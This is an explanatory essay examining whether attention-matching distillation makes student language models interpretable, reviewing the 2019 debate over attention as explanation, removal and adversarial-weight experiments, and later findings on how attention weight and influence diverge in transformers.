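# Attention as explanation: does matching a student model's attention to its teacher's show causal reasoning?

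## Attention weights, distillation and the argument to be tested

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to give answers that resemble those of a large one, the teacher. With language models, some researchers also try to make the student attend to the same words as the teacher. "Attend" here refers to attention weights, which are numbers that a model computes as it processes a text and that people can inspect. *Learning to Focus* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its student as "more interpretable and reliable" on the grounds that its attention follows the teacher's and avoids misleading words.

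A test score can establish whether the student is reliable. Interpretability is harder to establish because it concerns what happens inside the student. A person who inspects the attention weights should learn why the student answered as it did. Hernandez, Chang and Nordling (2025) give a good reason to want this in *Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients*, a study of image models. If a hospital runs a compressed model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, that model should highlight the same suspicious regions as the full one, so that clinicians can check its advice. The check is useful only if the highlighted region contributed to the compressed model's prediction. A highlight that merely falls where a radiologist would look could make matters worse by leading clinicians to trust the model without good reason.

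Researchers currently use this technique. Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, aim to teach a student model "not only what to predict but also where to look". Chen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning Capabilities in Small Models through Mixture-of-Layers Distillation with Stepwise Attention*, transfer the teacher's attention to key words at each step of a solution, because they think the way this attention shifts between steps encodes clues for the reasoning.

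### How an attention head works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). It passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each revise them, then uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. Most language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced. In a transformer, attention heads carry information between the vectors at different positions.

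A head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices, whose entries the model learned in training. This yields three new vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. People often gloss the query as a request for some kind of information and the key as a label for what a position holds. The picture helps, though nothing in the arithmetic obliges the numbers to work that way. To gather information for position $s$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $s$ with the key at each position $t$ and divides it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then turns these scores into attention weights:

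$$\alpha_{s,t}=\frac{\exp(q_s\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q_s\cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights for one $s$ add up to 1. If three positions have scores 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A position can therefore gain weight because its own score rose or because the others fell.

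The head's output at $s$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$o_s=\sum_t \alpha_{s,t}\,v_t$$

If the three values were the single numbers 3, −1 and 4, the output would be about 2.1. The output depends on both the values and the weights, which set how much each value contributes. The model then joins the outputs of all the heads in the layer, multiplies them by another matrix and adds the result to the vector already at that position. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the next layer begins.

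A heatmap shows the weights, with darker shading on the tokens that receive more. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) note in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* that these weights are easy to extract from a model and tempting to use as explanations. Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer, had already suggested that, as a side benefit, self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". They printed some attention patterns and noticed that many seemed related to the grammar and meaning of the sentences.

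Their original design had eight heads in each attention layer. The model that Saha Roy (2026) studied in *Characterize Then Distill* has 40 layers of 40 heads, so it produces 1,600 tables of weights for a single text. A single heatmap therefore shows either one head or an average over several. Arib and colleagues, for instance, average over the heads of the final layer.

### What distillation passes on

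Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. They proposed treating a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a quite different network could also implement. Much of that knowledge is in the probabilities the network assigns to wrong answers, which a student trained only on correct labels doesn't receive. For example, a good image classifier gives a picture of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck, and a far smaller probability of being a carrot.

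Hinton and colleagues soften the teacher's output probabilities by dividing its output scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The student then trains on these softened probabilities. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when it trained alone and 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened outputs. A student that had never seen a 3 during distillation classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after the researchers corrected its bias against that digit. These results did not require the student's internal workings to resemble the teacher's.

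The usual measure of how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a vocabulary $V$, *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v\in V}P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 while the student gives each a third, the divergence is about 0.27 with the teacher as $P$ and about 0.31 with the roles reversed. In the experiments in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), training with the teacher as $P$ spread the student's probabilities over more tokens, while training with the student as $P$ concentrated them.

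A standard output loss combines this divergence with an ordinary penalty for missing the correct answer:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{labels}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}})$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. For a language model, the trainer computes the divergence at each position in a text and averages the results. In the on-policy variant, now common, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. The training signal can then be crude. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2026) replaced the divergence with a reward of +1 wherever the teacher gave the student's token a higher probability than the student did, and −1 wherever it gave a lower one. The average score of one of the students on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.0 to 65.1, compared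 with 64.1 under the usual loss.

All these losses compare outputs and don't directly constrain how the student computes them. Attention matching adds a term that penalises differences between the two models' attention weights. The weights for one query add up to 1, like probabilities, so the KL divergence can measure these differences too. Attention matching is appealing because outputs may reveal too little about how a model works, and attention weights are closer to that process.

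### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whether a heatmap explains anything depends on what an explanation is required to do. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented case to show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model. A system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users make better decisions because the heatmaps look sensible when the answer is correct, but none of the heatmaps shows how the model reached its answer. This becomes a serious problem when a judge consults a model that predicts reoffending and assumes the explanation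 gives the model's actual reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation.

They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also warn against accepting any design's "inherent interpretability" without evidence, using attention as their example.

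In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) split an explanation into evidence and interpretation. Attention weights are evidence because they are objective numbers from inside the model. They become an explanation only when someone adds an interpretation, such as "a high weight marks an important word", which Rizzo and colleagues treat as a hypothesis that needs testing.

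Attention matching makes the testing more pressing. It trains the student to produce heatmaps like the teacher's, and the heatmaps would look alike even if the rest of the student used the weights quite differently. A person who takes the resemblance as evidence of how the student works could therefore be wrong.

### Four things a heatmap may show

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) includes an attention heatmap from a model that classifies film reviews. The reviewer calls the film a waste of time, the heatmap highlights the word "waste", and the model gives the review a score of 0.01, which is strongly negative. Readers could interpret the heatmap in at least four ways, each requiring stronger evidence than the one before.

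The most modest reading of an attention heatmap is that it shows where the model "looks". "Looks" is a metaphor for the attention weights, so this reading is true as long as the software reported the weights correctly, but it explains very little.

A stronger reading of the heatmap is that it shows which tokens the output depends on. If so, replacing "waste" with a neutral word and leaving the rest of the review unchanged would shift the verdict. Testing that prediction requires an experiment, because the weights don't contain the result. Jain and Wallace identify this reading as an implicit assumption in much of the earlier work that offered attention as an explanation. Lopardo and colleagues illustrate the trouble it can cause by applying seven explanation methods to one sentence from a sentiment task. All seven marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only the two that relied on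 attention weights ranked "popular" first. Attention weights also cannot be negative, so a heatmap of them cannot show that a word counted against the verdict. Moreover, a single number per word suits a model in which each word contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg list that independence among the assumptions behind heatmap explanations, without endorsing it. The phrase "not a waste of time" gives reason to doubt it, since "not" changes what "waste" contributes.

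Even if the verdict does depend on "waste", it remains open how the model computes the verdict from that word. The word might supply a negative score that the model adds to others, or it might mark the sentence from which another head takes the real clue. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined models built to leave as little doubt as possible about which words the verdict depends on. One component selects some words of the text, and a second makes the decision from those words alone, so the unselected words cannot influence the second component directly. Even so, when Jacovi and Goldberg gave a separate classifier only the positions of the selected words, it correctly predicted one such model's verdicts on film reviews 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. The selecting component could have already determined the verdict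 and encoded it in the pattern of positions, in which case the words themselves would not matter. As they point out, the experiment does not prove that this happened, but it does show that knowing which words the second component received is not enough to rule it out.

Finally, people may see reasoning in the heatmap, such as that the model judged the film bad because the reviewer felt the time was wasted. Jacovi and Goldberg call this social attribution, the habit of reading human-like aims and beliefs into a process. They distinguish it from causal attribution, which concerns the chain of events that produced the output. People can move quickly from one to the other. *Gated Relational Alignment via Confidence-based Distillation for Efficient VLMs* (2026) attributes a larger model's superior visual reasoning to its meaningful attention patterns, after comparing a 13-billion-parameter and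 a 7-billion-parameter model on a picture of someone using a banana as a telephone receiver. When the question is what object serves as the receiver, the larger model's attention settles on the banana in its later layers, while the smaller model's stays scattered. The attribution may be correct, but the heatmaps show only where each model's attention falls, and the same difference would appear if attention settled on the banana as a by-product of some other computation that found the answer.

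### The argument in four premises

The case for calling an attention-matched student interpretable can now be set out in steps:

1. The teacher's attention shows what its output depends on.
2. Training brings the student's attention into line with the teacher's.
3. A student with the same attention depends on the same tokens in the same way.
4. That dependence is reasoning, and a person can read it off the weights.

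If all four premises hold, the student's heatmap shows the teacher's reasoning at work in a smaller model. Premise 2 is the easiest to check, because it only requires comparing the two models' attention weights, preferably on texts not used in training. But it can be true while the other three are false, in which case the student has accurately copied weights that do not explain the teacher's reasoning.

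The argument depends on premise 3 more than the premise's wording suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers who test explanations often assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Premise 3 has the same form, with attention in place of predictions. It is somewhat more credible than the assumption about predictions because attention is internal to the model. But a head's output depends on value vectors as well as attention weights, and two models can have identical attention weights but different value vectors.

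The premises need not hold in every case. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that strict faithfulness is probably out of reach for any method, and that it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. The argument could also be useful for some purposes even if premise 4 fails. The clinician with the X-ray might be content to know that the verdict depends on the shadow in the left lung, whether or not anything in the model counts as reasoning.

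Not everyone who matches attention needs the whole argument. Arib and colleagues claim better accuracy and training that uses fewer resources, and those results would stand even if attention weights explained nothing. Saha Roy does want a student whose decisions people can trace, but treats attention patterns only as suggestions about what a head does, then tests them by removing heads, copying their outputs into the model's run on another patient's record, and blocking what they attend to. Even with these tests, Saha Roy does not claim that the method copies the teacher's algorithm into the student.

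## The 2019 debate over whether attention explains a prediction

Premise 1 is that a model's attention shows what its output depends on. Researchers first tested this systematically in 2019, on models far simpler than current ones. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, note that the debate mostly concerned text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Such a classifier produces one attention weight per word, so there are no multiple heads to choose among or average over.

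The encoder, the part that turns words into vectors, was usually a BiLSTM (a bidirectional long short-term memory network). One half of it reads the text from left to right and the other half from right to left. Each half carries a running vector that it revises at every word, and the two vectors at position $t$ together form the hidden state $h_t$. The hidden state at "waste" can therefore hold information from any other word in the review. A small attention component, trained along with everything else, gives each hidden state a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_t$. The hidden states also serve as the value vectors. For a yes-or-no task, the last layer computes

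$$\hat{y}=\sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t z_t\Big),\qquad z_t=\theta\cdot h_t$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each position contributes a single number, $z_t$, and the attention weights set how the model averages those numbers.

### Attention against other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention faithfully explains a prediction, words with high attention weights should also rank highly on other measures of importance, and a different set of weights should produce a different prediction.

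They trained models to classify film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, newsgroup posts on baseball or hockey, news articles, and hospital discharge summaries. Other models answered questions about CNN articles and the short artificial stories in the bAbI dataset, or judged whether one sentence follows from another. Average text length ranged from 8 words in the easiest bAbI task to about 2,200 in the anaemia discharge summaries.

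To check the correlation, they computed two other measures of each word's importance. The gradient measure is how fast the output changes when the input at that word changes slightly while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how much the output changes when the word is removed from the text. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare the word ranking from each measure with the attention ranking. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relation.

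With a BiLSTM encoder, the mean correlation between attention and gradients ran from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks and classes. With a much simpler encoder, which processes each word separately before the model takes the weighted average, it ran from 0.48 to 0.84. Some of the means from Jain and Wallace show how wide the gap was:

| Task and class | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
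|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST), negative | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb), negative | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI questions needing two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

On the full film reviews, a $\tau$ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients ranked just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with the half expected by chance. Attention was informative there, but the heatmap's ordering would often mislead a reader who trusted it.

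Kendall's $\tau$ can understate agreement on long reviews. A long review contains many irrelevant words, and how these words are ranked is mostly noise, which lowers the correlation even if both measures agree on the few words that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but reply that the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet those two measures agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, except on the sentence-pair task. Jain and Wallace still concede that attention might closely match the other measures on the top few words.

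### Why the encoder matters

The gap between the two encoders suggests that the problem lies in what the weights apply to. In a BiLSTM, attention assigns weights to hidden states, each of which may draw on the whole text, but the heatmap shows each weight on the word at the same position. If the network carries information about "waste" forward to the hidden state at "time", a high weight on "time" may reflect the presence of "waste". In the averaging model, the vector at "time" depends only on that word, so its weight does apply to the word shown in the heatmap.

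Part of the averaging model's good result is built into the arithmetic, however. Lopardo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a classifier with one attention layer and no recurrent encoder. With a single head, for a word whose input vector is $e_t$, it is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f=\alpha_t\left[W_v^{\top}W_\ell^{\top}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_\ell\,(v_t-\bar{v})\,W_k^{\top}q\right]$$

Here $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the values and keys, $W_\ell$ is the final layer, $q$ is the query and $\bar{v}$ is the head's output. Inside the brackets, the first term is the effect of changing what the word passes on, and the second is the effect of changing how much weight it receives. Both are multiplied by $\alpha_t$. When the attention weights stay fixed, as they did in the gradient experiment, only the first term remains. A word's importance is then its attention weight times the strength of its own effect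 on the output, so it naturally correlates with the attention weight.

The leave-one-out results are better evidence, because the model can recompute its attention weights after a word is deleted. Jain and Wallace again found a higher correlation for the averaging encoder, by about 0.375 on average, so the arithmetic cannot fully explain the difference. Attempts to repair the BiLSTM support the same conclusion. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes two of them. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) trained hidden states to differ more from one another, and Tutek and Šnajder (2020) tied each hidden state more closely to its own word. Both changes made the attention weights more faithful.

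Even without a recurrent encoder, attention weights are not sufficient to explain a prediction. In the model that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, a word can receive a large weight but have no influence because the final layer maps its value vector to zero. They also derived an approximate formula for LIME, a method that replaces random words with a placeholder and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. A word's LIME score is roughly proportional to the difference between its weighted value and the placeholder's, after both pass through the final layer. Unlike the attention weight, this score falls to about zero when the placeholder would have contributed the same. Their proofs cover one layer, without the further nonlinear steps of a full transformer, and the LIME formula assumes a long text in which no word repeats.

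### The same prediction from other weights

Jain and Wallace first shuffled the attention weights to test whether the prediction would change. They kept the hidden states fixed, randomly reassigned the weights to positions 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in output. In many texts the change was tiny even though one word had originally received a large weight.

"Attention is not Explanation" also tested the worst case by using an optimiser to search, for each text, for attention weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (or 0.05 for question answering). The paper measured the difference in weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence that ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69. For many texts, the search found weights close to that maximum.

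In the review that calls its film a waste of time, the search moved the attention weight from "waste" to "was", and the score stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

The formula for $\hat{y}$ shows how this can happen. If the encoder has spread the negative verdict across the review, so that $z_t$ lies between −4.7 and −4.5 at every position, any weighted average also lies in that range. The output then stays between 0.009 and 0.011 whatever the weights are. When the positions carry different information, the weights can change the output. For example, if $z_t$ is −6 at "waste" and 0 everywhere else, a weight of 0.77 on "waste" gives an output of about 0.01, while a weight of 0.1 gives about 0.35.

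In the hospital records of patients with diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the model's predictions considerably, and very different weights that preserved those predictions were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are strong evidence of diabetes and that the prediction drops when the model gives them too little weight. For patients without diabetes, very different weights were easy to find, since no particular word establishes the absence of the disease.

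### Removing the most-attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They checked only whether the attention weights identify the hidden states that matter to the classification, not whether those states correspond to particular words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran the final layer. Without the rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink towards zero, unlike the inputs the final layer was trained on.

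Serrano and Smith tested models that sorted questions into ten topics or guessed the star rating of a review. Their main models use attention twice, first over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences, and the tests examined the sentence weights. A text typically had ten or fewer sentences. In models with recurrent encoders, removing the most-attended sentence changed the decision in 9.2% to 14.4% of texts, depending on the dataset, while removing another sentence at random changed it in 1.8% to 5.4%. The top weight therefore carried information, but in more than 85% of texts the model gave the same answer without the sentence it had weighted most.

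A sentence may have contributed to a decision even if removing it leaves the decision unchanged. If three sentences in a question each mention football, the topic remains clear after any one of them is removed. Serrano and Smith think such redundancy probably explains part of the result, and it is a reason to remove several items together. They removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, then did the same in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. For every model with an encoder, the number of texts in which the gradient order needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number in which the attention order needed fewer.

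Ranking items by gradient was better for finding a group of items that together supported the decision, but ranking them by attention was often better for finding a single influential item. In 14 of the 24 models that Serrano and Smith tested, removing the top item by attention changed the decision more often than removing the top item by gradient.

Serrano and Smith found that in many models, they had to remove a large share of the attended items before the decision changed. Some of the models attended directly to words, often hundreds of them, and in several cases nearly all the items in the median text had to be removed. A softmax usually produces a few large weights and many small ones, so a heatmap looks as though it has isolated the reason for a decision, but changing the decision often required removing many of the low-weight items too. Even a perfect ranking of the items by importance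 wouldn't help a reader much if the explanation consisted of several hundred words.

The encoder also affected these results. Decisions flipped after fewer removals when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. In the sentence-level models without an encoder, removing the top sentence changed 20.7% to 41.4% of decisions. In the models without encoders, attention also ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. The removal results agree with the contrast between the BiLSTM and averaging models, and they don't depend on a gradient measure that includes the attention weight.

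A later study, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022), is more favourable to attention over recurrent states. It grouped hidden states by attention rank, with the most-attended state of every text in one group, the second most-attended in another, and so on. It then estimated each group's mutual information with the output, which is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. With a BiLSTM and the additive form of attention that most of the 2019 experiments used, higher-ranked states consistently tended to carry more information, but this relation broke down where the weights were close together. However, a hidden state can be informative because the encoder has already copied the answer into it, and many other states may contain the same answer. Removing a state with high mutual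 information might therefore leave the model's answer unchanged.

### Weights that no trained model produced

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation experiment convincing but object to the search for alternative weights. A model's attention weights come from a component trained together with the encoder and the final layer. The search bypassed that component and set new weights directly, separately for each text, so it did not show that any trained model would put its weight on "was". A real alternative would need one set of parameters that produces the unusual weights across a whole dataset.

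The objection rules out the claim that the altered heatmap explains the original prediction equally well, since the original model never used those weights. But changing the weights can still be informative, even if the model would never produce the new weights by itself. If someone holds the hidden states fixed, changes the weights and sees no change in output, the output is insensitive to that change. This counts against reading a large weight as a sign of large influence.

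Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the two-class tasks with BiLSTM encoders. They first tested whether the models needed attention at all, by retraining them with the attention weights fixed to be equal and comparing F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts and from 0.964 to 0.960 on the news articles. On the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped both news tasks from their later tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The newsgroup posts had also given Jain and Wallace their lowest correlations, so some of the most striking evidence against attention came from a task in which the models barely needed it.

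They next trained eight models from different random starting values to measure how much attention weights vary without an adversary. The weights were surprisingly stable on the short film-review sentences but varied a great deal between runs for patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that the search had found for those patients less remarkable. An attention heatmap for such a patient therefore depends partly on the random starting values.

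In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary: a complete second model that learned to give the same predictions as the first while attending differently. For each text, its loss was

$$L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The subscripts $a$ and $b$ stand for the adversary and the original model. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' output probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss favors attention that differs from the original model's. With a plus sign before $\lambda$, the loss would train the adversary to match the original model's attention.

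The adversaries largely succeeded in matching the original models' scores with different attention. On the full film reviews, one adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615 from the original attention, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 score of 0.905 against the original's 0.902. On the diabetes records, an adversary with a divergence of 0.409 matched the original score of 0.775, but pushing the divergence to 0.646 lowered the score to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate in most of these tasks, though much less easy than the text-by-text search had suggested. In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the search had put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread its weight over several.

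With $\lambda$ at zero, the second model learned only to reproduce the first one's predictions, as a student does in ordinary distillation, except that it had the same design as its teacher. Its attention was still close to the first model's, with average divergences from 0.043 on the full film reviews to 0.098 on the diabetes records. So similar attention can arise when a model is trained only to give similar answers, but a small change in the loss function can remove the similarity while barely reducing accuracy.

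### One model's attention in another model

Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining test uses an early case of attention transfer to judge explanations. They built a simple classifier that processes each word separately from its neighbours and then averages the results. They supplied the averaging weights for each text from outside the model and kept them fixed during training and testing. If a BiLSTM's attention marks important words, it should help this classifier more than equal weights do. An adversary's attention should help as much as the BiLSTM's if it is an equally good explanation.

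The table gives the F1 scores from Wiegreffe and Pinter, with the two versions of the BiLSTM model for comparison.

| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, its own attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
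| Simple model, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, BiLSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

In all four tasks, the simple model did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it had learned itself. On the diabetes records, the BiLSTM's weights raised its score from 0.404 with equal weights to 0.753, almost as high as the BiLSTM's own score. Arbitrary weights would not have this effect, so Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the trained weights encode some measure of a word's importance that doesn't depend on the model that produced them.

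The adversary's attention was usually a poor guide, and on both film-review tasks it was far worse than equal weights. The anaemia task was the exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to a few informative words that are hard for an adversary to avoid. The adversary's attention also stayed closer to the original on this task than on the others. They take the poor scores on the other tasks as evidence that the adversary's heatmaps are not as good as the original ones at explaining predictions.

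The adversary's result also gives a reason to doubt that attention is faithful. The adversary scored 0.905 on the full reviews, even though its attention had lowered the simple model's score to 0.700. A trained BiLSTM can thus classify reviews as well as the original while attending to words that are of little use by themselves, presumably because its hidden states already contain what it needs from the rest of the text. A person reading that model's heatmap would learn little about which words determined the prediction, and could not detect this problem from the model's accuracy.

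The simple model may also do well with the original attention weights because they carry part of the BiLSTM's prediction. The BiLSTM computes the weights after reading the whole text, and the simple model gets them at test time as well as in training. If a mixed review contains "brilliant" and "dull", and the BiLSTM tends to put its weight on "dull" when it classifies the review as negative, the simple model can recover that prediction from the highlighted word. The test measures how useful the weights are to a second model, not how much the BiLSTM relied on the highlighted words.

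The simple model also does not copy how the BiLSTM processes text. It trains its own word vectors and final layer, and it represents "good" identically in "a good film" and "not a good film", whereas the BiLSTM can represent the word differently in the two phrases. On the full reviews, the two models used the same attention weights and scored 0.905 and 0.902, even though the simple model could not combine words before averaging. This is already a problem for premise 3, because the models had identical attention and nearly identical accuracy but performed different computations. An attention-matched student has a harder task than the simple model because it must learn to produce the weights itself.

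### What each side concedes

Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth about a model, and they admit that there is no agreed threshold for how strongly attention should correlate with either. They also anticipated the main objection to their search for alternative attention weights, which is that those weights might be unlikely under the model's attention component. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that alternative attention exists even for properly trained models, and say this should make anyone looking for the one true interpretation of a prediction cautious.

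The deeper disagreement is over whether an explanation must be unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so a second explanation does not make the first one false. They add that uniqueness should not be required at all if an explanation only has to be plausible. Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several good explanations, but think the model should then highlight all of them.

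Whether attention can be defended as "an explanation" depends on why several heatmaps fit the same prediction. A review may contain two damning phrases, either of which would be enough for a negative verdict. A heatmap that marks only one of them is still an explanation, though an incomplete one, because it shows a real reason for the verdict. But if the encoder has spread information about the verdict across every hidden state, the weights can land on "was" even though that word is no reason for the verdict. The heatmap can look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires changing the words and running the model again.

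Later critics also questioned the requirement that attention correlate with other explanation methods, which both sides had accepted. Bibal and colleagues report that Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with several established explanation methods and found only slight agreement among any of them. If these methods disagree, a low correlation with one of them is weak evidence against attention. The disagreement weakens the argument from gradients more than the argument from removing items, since removal measures a change in the model's own output.

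The kind of task may also matter. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that altering the learned attention weights had little effect on performance when a model classified a single text, but seriously degraded it when the model had to relate two texts, as in translation or in judging whether one sentence follows from another. They concluded that attention does appear to explain the output in the second kind of task. This seems to conflict with the low correlations of 0.17 to 0.30 that Jain and Wallace found for BiLSTM models on the harder bAbI questions and the CNN articles. Both results can hold if the answer depends on which hidden states the model selects, but those states mix information from many words. The weights would then strongly affect the answer, but a heatmap that assigns them to individual words could still mislead.

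Later work, which Bibal and colleagues recount, also showed that a model can be trained to give little attention to words it still uses to make its predictions. In AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a plain-language account of their work, Wiegreffe and Pinter caution against any "one-size-fits-all stance" and encourage researchers to test attention separately for each task and setting.

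Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone should try to explain predictions with attention when saliency methods, such as gradients and word removal, already aim to measure how much each input matters. Bibal and colleagues answer that a model learns its attention weights anyway, so it would be convenient if they could also serve as the explanation.

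## Why attention weight and influence come apart in transformers

The classifiers in the 2019 debate had one attention step, placed just before the final layer. A language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and many of them are dozens of layers away from the output. Premise 1, that the teacher's attention shows what its output depends on, can therefore fail in more ways. A large weight may apply to a vector that is close to zero, or to one that no longer represents the word at its position. Later layers may also not use the head's output. Even so, researchers have intervened on some individual heads and found that their attention matters much as a heatmap suggests.

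### Large weights on short vectors

Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.9 to a position whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a position whose value vector has length 5. After the head multiplies each value vector by its weight, the first position contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second a vector of length 0.5. A heatmap of the attention weights would highlight the first position, although the second contributes a vector more than five times as long.

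In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words. They multiplied each value vector by the head's output matrix to get $f(x_j)$, the vector that the head would add to the model's running vector if position $j$ had all the weight. They scaled this vector by the attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ and used the length of the result, $\|\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\|$, as the contribution of position $j$ to position $i$.

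Weights and vector lengths were almost unrelated for ordinary words (a rank correlation of −0.06) but negatively correlated for the separator tokens that mark the end of a paragraph in BERT's input (−0.69). Many heads gave separators very large weights, but the separators' vectors were so short that they contributed little. Rarer words also had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while the weights had almost no relation to rarity (0.06), so a heatmap of the weights would not show that BERT treated common and rare words differently.

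Researchers can check attention against human judgement in translation, because annotators can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. Using the best layer of a translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues recovered these pairings with an error rate of 29.8% from the attention weights alone and 25.0% from the lengths of the weighted vectors. Length is still an incomplete measure of influence, since two long vectors can cancel each other out, and a long vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use.

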